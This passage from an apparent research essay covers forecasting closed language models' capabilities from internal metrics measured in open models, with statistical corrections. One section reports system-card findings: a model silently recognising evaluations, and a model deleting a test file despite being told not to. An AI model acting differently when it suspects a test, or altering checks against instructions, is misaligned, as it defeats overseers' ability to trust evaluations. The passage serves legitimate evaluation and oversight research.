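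Adding one direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. Researchers use another to score possible answers by how correct they appear. The table gives the average effect of each transferred direction as a percentage of the effect of the second model's own direction.

| Direction | Map fitted on ordinary questions | Map also fitted on prompts like those in the task |
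|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 54% | 102% |
| Correctness, ARC science questions | 16% | 88% |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) | 77% | 98% |

A sentiment probe, which separates positive from negative reviews, gave similar results. After transfer, its accuracy was 81.7% with the general map and 89.6% with the better one, compared with 89.5% for the second model's own probe. Random directions had almost no effect on refusal, so the effect depended on the specific direction transferred. Success depended little on model family or size. With the better map, a direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked as well in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the larger model's own direction.

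The prompts used to fit the map mattered much more. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems transferred 2% of the refusal effect. Armstrong and colleagues therefore describe convergence as agreement within the regions that a map has covered, rather than one shared representation. They took activations from halfway or three-quarters of the way through each model, so the results extend well beyond the earliest layers but do not cover the last ones.

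Different open models do have closely corresponding internal directions for some properties. This is strong evidence that findings about one model can be informative about another. But probe accuracy may not have the same relation to capability in every model. The models' own sentiment probes were 92% accurate in the smallest Llama and 93% accurate in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but without help from a correctness direction, the two models got 37% and 58% of the ARC questions right. Although the sentiment probe transfers well, a forecaster can learn almost nothing from it about that difference in ARC scores.

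The method also requires activations from the second model, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. Armstrong and colleagues did not test whether circuits, groups of components that carry out a computation together, transfer in the same way.

### Which metrics the argument helps

The convergence argument is most useful when similarity is measured by nearest neighbours. In open models, this measure rises with scores on knowledge-based tests, as long as the inputs are informative. A forecaster could reasonably use it for similar open models and similar tests.

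The evidence supports reusing a linear probe's direction in another model after fitting a suitable map between the two models' representations. It gives less support to forecasts based on a probe's accuracy, because a probe can read a property equally well in a weak model and a strong one. Such forecasts need separate evidence that accuracy tracks the capability in question.

The convergence argument gives little reason to expect effective rank and weight spectra to match across models. Two models can have the same nearest neighbours for every input while their weight matrices have quite different spectra, and training choices are known to change those spectra.

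The first premise has moderate support for nearest neighbours, and the third has support for the transfer of some probes and steering directions, but the evidence for both comes from open models. These studies have not tested the second premise, that closed frontier models follow the same trend, with any of these metrics. Convergence therefore cannot yet justify treating a sample of only open models as representative.

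## Checks and corrections for an open-only sample

Forecasters who cannot assume that models converge can still correct some errors and estimate how large others might be. The methods that take the least work use only the models already in their sample.

### Holding out whole families

If a researcher tests a forecast by holding out a few models at random, the data used to fit the curve will still include other models from most of the held-out models' families. A closed model usually has no family members in that data, so it is fairer to hold out a whole family, fit the curve to the other families and predict the capabilities of the held-out family.

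Suppose four model families lie 6 points above, 2 above, 2 below and 6 below a common line, with little scatter within each family. A fit with a separate level for each family predicts a single hidden model almost perfectly, because it can estimate the family's level from the other models in it. If a whole family is hidden, the forecaster can only use the average of the other three, and the typical error is about 6 points.

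Holding out a model family can reveal effect heterogeneity and differences in recipe between open families. The failed forecast from ESM-2 to AMPLIFY was such a test. But the held-out family is also open, so the test can't detect an error that affects every open family, such as one caused by a shared teacher.

Forecasters can also test their forecasts on models released later. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves meant to lie above 98% of open-weight models with the same pre-training compute. Each curve was fitted to one period and checked against the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, more newer models than expected scored above the curve, especially in the earliest comparison.

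This is encouraging for forecasts of open models a few months ahead. However, the researchers tested only compute levels that occurred in both periods, not larger budgets. They also warn that the true limit could be higher if an underrepresented type of recipe consistently does better for its compute.

### Estimating a slope for each family

A hierarchical model is a compromise between fitting one line to all families and fitting each family alone. *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for Tailoring Metric Thresholds* describes the method for files grouped into software projects. Applied to models grouped into families, it gives each family j its own level and slope:

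capability = αⱼ + βⱼ × M.

The method then pulls each family's estimate towards the average of all families, most strongly when the family has little data. Suppose slopes average 2 across families, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one family's data give a slope of 3 with a standard error of 0.5, the family's slope and the average get equal weight, and the estimate is 2.5. With a standard error of 0.1, the estimate would be 2.96.

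For a closed family with no internal measurements, the best guess for the slope is 2, with a 95% range of about 1 to 3. At a metric value 6 units above the pool's average, that range alone adds about 6 points of uncertainty in each direction. A single pooled line would not show this uncertainty.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) uses such a model for multilingual test scores, with a separate level and slope on active parameters for each family. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lets only the level vary and uses the same slopes for all families. That requires less data, but it would miss a family whose metric relates differently to capability.

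Both versions assume that a new family resembles a random draw from the same distribution as the old ones. Cai and colleagues call families a "working grouping" instead of a probability sample of all possible families. Closed models may not fit this assumption. If closed families have systematically steeper slopes than open ones, the hierarchical model's interval will be centred in the wrong place, and adding more open families will not correct it.

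Even one model from the new family can help a lot, though not reliably. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected training results for 485 models and found that the parameters of scaling laws often differ dramatically between families. They took the effect of model size from earlier work and estimated the other parameters from the family itself. Using checkpoints of OLMo models with a billion parameters, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter version with an error below 1%. For OPT, an older family from Meta, the error at 175 billion parameters was 37% when they extrapolated from 8.7 billion and 15% from 30 billion. For comparison, repeated training runs of the same design differ by only about 3.5%.

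Those errors are for loss, so an internal metric could transfer better or worse. To use the same approach on a closed family, outsiders would need the internals of at least one of its models.

### Reweighting the pool

If open and closed models differ in how often they have some known feature, a forecaster can give more weight to the open models that resemble closed ones. Each open model's weight is

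weight = share of closed models with its features / share of open models with its features.

Suppose three-quarters of closed models had heavy reinforcement learning, but only 10 of 40 open models did. At a certain metric value, open models with heavy reinforcement learning score 30 on average and the others score 20. The open average is 22.5, but weighting the two groups by their shares among closed models gives 27.5.

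The table shows what happens as heavily trained models become rarer in the pool. The last column gives the number of equally weighted models that would provide the same precision, calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

| Open models with heavy reinforcement learning | Weight of each | Weight of each other model | Equivalent number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
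| 10 of 40 | 3 | 0.33 | 17 |
| 1 of 40 | 30 | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| 0 of 40 | Undefined | 0.25 | None |

If the sample has only one heavily trained model, the reweighted forecast depends almost entirely on it, and if there are none to reweight, the forecaster must rely on an assumed formula. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) makes a similar distinction for benchmark scores. Its method fills in missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but it treats predicting the scores of a stronger model with no comparable peer in the table as a separate problem, better suited to a scaling law.

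Reweighting also corrects only for features that the forecaster knows for both open and closed models. Outsiders usually have to guess how much reinforcement learning a model received, for example.

### How large a hidden difference would have to be

A forecaster who can't measure a recipe difference can still calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis, and Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh developed a version for medical prediction models. In the simplest case, the population difference is

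error = g × d,

where g is the number of points that one unit of a hidden feature adds to capability when the metric is fixed, and d is how much more of that feature closed models have than open models with the same metric value.

Suppose the forecast for a closed model is 62% on a knowledge exam, and a regulator plans to act at 70%. A hidden difference between open and closed models would have to raise the score by 8 points to reach that threshold. If each standard deviation of the hidden feature adds 2 points, closed models would need to be 4 standard deviations higher on it than open models. They would need to be 2 standard deviations higher if each adds 4 points, and 1 higher if each adds 8.

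Other errors account for part of the 8 points. If the forecaster underestimated the closed model's metric by 1.5 units and each unit is worth 2 points, that error accounts for 3 points, and the hidden feature has to account for only the remaining 5.

To judge whether 8 points is a lot, the forecaster needs to compare it with the effect of a real recipe difference. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 open base models trained before and after November 2023. At equal pre-training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, mainly, it seems, because developers had begun to include training material resembling the tests. A hidden difference of that size would almost overturn the example forecast for an exam like MMLU and would easily overturn it for one like GSM8K.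 The comparison is rough because these gaps were measured at equal compute, not at equal values of an internal metric.

Sensitivity analysis is mainly useful for separating conclusions that a modest difference in training recipe could reverse from those that would hold even under a large one. It doesn't correct the forecast or show in which direction the forecast is wrong.

### Changing one feature at a time

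Controlled experiments can estimate g. Kulkarni and colleagues did this for effective rank by varying training settings across 108 small models. An outsider could do the same for a probe, for example by training otherwise identical models with and without distillation and comparing their probe accuracy at equal capability.

Training a suite of models with different recipes deals with recipe confounding more convincingly than a statistical adjustment, because the researcher knows what changed. But the suite has to include several runs of each recipe, since random variation can be as large as the recipe's effect. It may also miss details that nobody considers part of a recipe. Choshen and colleagues point out that Pythia's developers corrected inconsistencies in their code and retrained the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the two versions differ in loss by 40%.

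Most such suites are small because training is expensive, so a forecaster must also assume that the effect stays the same at frontier scale. Outside researchers also can't build a suite that varies a technique closed developers have kept secret.

### Giving every model the same extra training

Researchers can try to cancel differences in how models were trained, without finding out what those differences are, by training all the models further on the same data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with their 56 models, which had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K.

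As a controlled check, they also made copies of the older models, trained the copies on the same kind of material and compared them with the originals. The comparison showed a gap much like the one between newer and older models, and further training of both groups then removed it.

| Comparison | MMLU gap (points) | GSM8K gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer against older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
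| The same models after equal extra training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with task training against the originals | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups after equal extra training | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Newer models' advantage depended on the format of the questions. On ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they had no clear advantage when researchers scored models by the probability they assigned to each possible answer. When the researchers listed the answers as multiple-choice options, as in MMLU, newer models did much better than older ones. They had probably become better at that type of test, rather than memorising particular questions.

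Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later extended the method to 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuning 61 open models separately for each one. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters.

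The extra training can make the comparison depend on which training set the researcher picks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that the same base model can perform very differently after fine-tuning on different sets of reasoning problems. It proposes reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no separate training set. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) proves that if developers train strategically for a leaderboard, equal tuning before the test leads, under mild conditions, to a stable outcome in which the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality.

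This approach could improve the capability data in a representation-based forecast by removing scores that reflect practice for the test. But the studies measured benchmark performance, so they don't show that equal training makes internal metrics comparable. Fine-tuning also changes activations, so a researcher would have to decide whether to measure the metric before or after it. The result would also describe what a model can do after extra training, which may not be what a forecaster wants to know about a released product.

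Access is the larger obstacle, because outsiders can train open models however they like but need the developer's help to give a closed model the same training and measure its internals.

### Using outputs as a bridge

Outputs are the only evidence researchers can collect from both open and closed models, so a forecaster can fit a relation between two output measures on open models and check whether it holds for closed ones.

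Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, developed a method that suits this purpose. Ordinary scaling laws need a family of models trained at different sizes, but an observational scaling law uses models that already exist:

1. Collect standard benchmark scores for many models. The main analysis used 77 open base models from 21 families.
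2. Compress each model's scores into three numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most. The three numbers captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80%.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts performance on a harder task from those three numbers.

Within a model family, the first number rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Different families got different amounts of capability from the same compute. But the third step doesn't use compute, so the method also works for closed models with undisclosed training compute.

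The study's value as evidence about closed models depends partly on which models the researchers held out. In the main tests, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the other 30, all of them open. They also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

Ruan and colleagues included closed models in a separate test of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. They held out the top 10% of models on each of two benchmarks, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard, and predicted their performance accurately. Because they split the models by performance and did not hold out all the closed ones, the result is better evidence for predicting strong models from weak ones than for predicting closed models from open ones.

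A forecaster could easily repeat the test by dividing the models into open and closed. If the relation failed, there would be good reason to distrust a forecast based on internals too, provided that the closed systems had no extra tools or hidden instructions that could explain the difference. Success would be less informative, because the test doesn't use an internal metric.

For example, suppose agent performance is half the benchmark score in all models, open or closed, but the benchmark score is 10 times the internal metric in open models and 7 times in closed ones. A closed model with a metric of 6 would score 42 on the benchmark and 21 as an agent, so it would pass the bridge test. A forecast fitted on open models would use the same metric to predict scores of 60 and 30.

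Capability scores may also partly reflect preparation for the tests. Zhang and colleagues found that after models received equal extra training, a single component explained 86% of the variation in their scores. They suggest that the other components in ordinary scores may come from differences in exposure to each task. If developers of open and closed models prepare for the same benchmarks, the resulting relation could therefore transfer well between benchmarks but not to unfamiliar work.

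An output measure is a better proxy for an internal metric if it tracks that metric closely, which researchers can check in open models before applying the measure to closed ones. Nayan and colleagues found that the obvious proxy for evaluation awareness, skill at recognising test transcripts, had almost no correlation with the probe signal. Closed models' scores on *EvalDetectBench* are therefore little help in estimating their probe signals.

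### What Anthropic has measured inside Claude

Developers can measure their own closed models directly, and Anthropic publishes some results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) examines how often the model's activations suggested that it had recognised a test, including when it did not say so in writing.

The researchers used automated audits, in which the model faces simulated situations designed to reveal misbehaviour. They first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Then they applied an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns a model's activations into a short description in words, at the punctuation mark where the model often stores information about its upcoming reply. They counted descriptions such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation"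 as signs that the model was aware of being evaluated.

By this method, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no awareness in either the activations or the text, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed some awareness, usually without mentioning it in the text. For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company and found signs of awareness in seven (roughly 0.3%).

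It might be tempting to place this result on the curve for open models. For a detector that only answers yes or no, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two detection rates. Counting ambiguous turns as "no" gives

AUROC = 0.5 + (0.076 − 0.003) / 2 ≈ 0.54.

Manek's open models, with at most 32 billion parameters, scored between 0.59 and 0.87. The calculation puts a far more capable model below all of them, but the measurements are too different to conclude that its signal is weaker. The open-model studies used prompts from a dataset built to separate tests from deployment, whereas Anthropic removed the most obvious signs of testing from its audits. The verbaliser also describes the activations at a single point in a conversation, while the open-model probe covers a whole prompt.

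Changing only the tool would not solve the problem. Anthropic also built a probe from the average difference between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe the same situation without announcing one. Chaudhary and colleagues used a similar method with different prompts. Anthropic calls the probe somewhat noisy and reports that its results correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's. Two tools can give different results for the same model even when researchers have full access to it.

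A similar disagreement arose over a training episode in which the model deleted a test file despite being told not to modify such files. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a possible grader at about 10% of tokens. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into recurring features, showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser here and suspects that the autoencoders were too small to learn such a feature.

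Anthropic can use its internal access to run a test that outsiders can't. In an earlier version of the model, researchers weakened the directions associated with recognising tests and monitoring, and misaligned behaviour increased moderately. A forecaster interested in safety may find that effect on behaviour more useful than the strength of the signal.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) also covers experiments that suppress such directions. If the company kept its tools and prompts fixed, successive cards could show a trend across one developer's closed models, with fewer differences in training recipe for forecasters to account for. But the methods are still changing. Even within the Mythos Preview card, the suppression experiments used a slightly different set of scenarios from the main audits, and Anthropic warns that the figures may not match.

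The simplest way to compare closed models with open ones would be for developers of closed models to run a published probe on them, with its original prompts and rule for choosing layers, and report the result alongside their own measurements. Existing open-model probes are far from ideal, but taking the same flawed measurement in the same way on both groups can show whether they differ on that measurement.

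### Letting auditors see the internals

A developer that runs its own tests can choose which results to publish, so forecasters would prefer an independent auditor. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. The highest includes activations, gradients (which show how small changes in the weights would affect an output), fine-tuning, and comprehensive information about the model. Forecasters need that information as much as the internals, because they can't adjust for differences in training recipe without knowing what they are.

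Time is another limit. Two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reproducing a published probe might take less than a week, but studying how the metric relates to capability across several of a company's models would probably take longer.

Companies object that access could expose valuable secrets or help someone steal the weights. The concern is reasonable, since researchers have recovered details of a model's architecture from the token probabilities it returned. Charnock and colleagues also note that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. They suggest controlled interfaces, temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and, where necessary, supervised work on the company's premises. Some technical protections need further development. Secure enclaves, which let an evaluator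 run an analysis without seeing the underlying data, still require all parties to be online at the same time, and other privacy tools are too inefficient for large computations.

Forecasting may need less access than a full safety evaluation. An auditor could run a fixed probe inside the company and publish only its accuracy and a broad range for the model's size. Publishing a complete weight spectrum would be more sensitive, because the number of singular values reveals the dimensions of the matrix. Reporting effective rank as a percentage would reveal much less.

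Outsiders would still have to trust that the company had supplied the right model. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. Voluntary access would also create a selection problem, because the companies that agree to it may not be typical. Even so, measuring a few closed models would reveal far more about how open and closed models differ than measuring another large batch of open ones.

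### Closed developers' open models as test cases

Forecasters without special access can test their forecasts on open models from companies that mostly keep their best models closed. Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss probably share some data, methods and staff with those companies' flagship models. A forecaster could fit a curve to models from other developers and check whether it predicts Gemma and gpt-oss.

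Existing studies mostly pool such models with the rest. Six of the ten models in Chaudhary and colleagues' main fit were Gemma or gpt-oss models, so holding them out would have left only four. Zhang and colleagues' study of compute and benchmark scores also included Gemma 3 and gpt-oss among the newly released models it tested. Its data could be used to compare the outputs of different developers' models, but not the models' internals.

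A curve that failed on Gemma or gpt-oss would be a useful warning. Success would still leave doubt about whether the curve holds for the same company's flagship models, because these smaller models may have had different post-training or been distilled from a flagship. The test is better at detecting differences between companies than differences between one company's open and closed models.

Closed models whose weights are released later, such as xAI's older Grok models, avoid some of these problems. The released weights may not match every version the company served, but they let outsiders study something much closer to a real closed product. Before such a release, forecasters could publish a prediction of the internal metric and its relation to capability, as Ruan and colleagues did for benchmark performance. They could then test it once the weights are available.

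A few successes would be modest evidence. If a method's 80% intervals are accurate, three independent forecasts will all succeed 51% of the time. If the intervals contain the true value only half the time, all three will still succeed 12.5% of the time, so three successes would favour the accurate method by about four to one. Companies also tend to release old models after stronger ones have replaced them, so the test would show whether the relation held for an earlier frontier, and training methods may have changed since.
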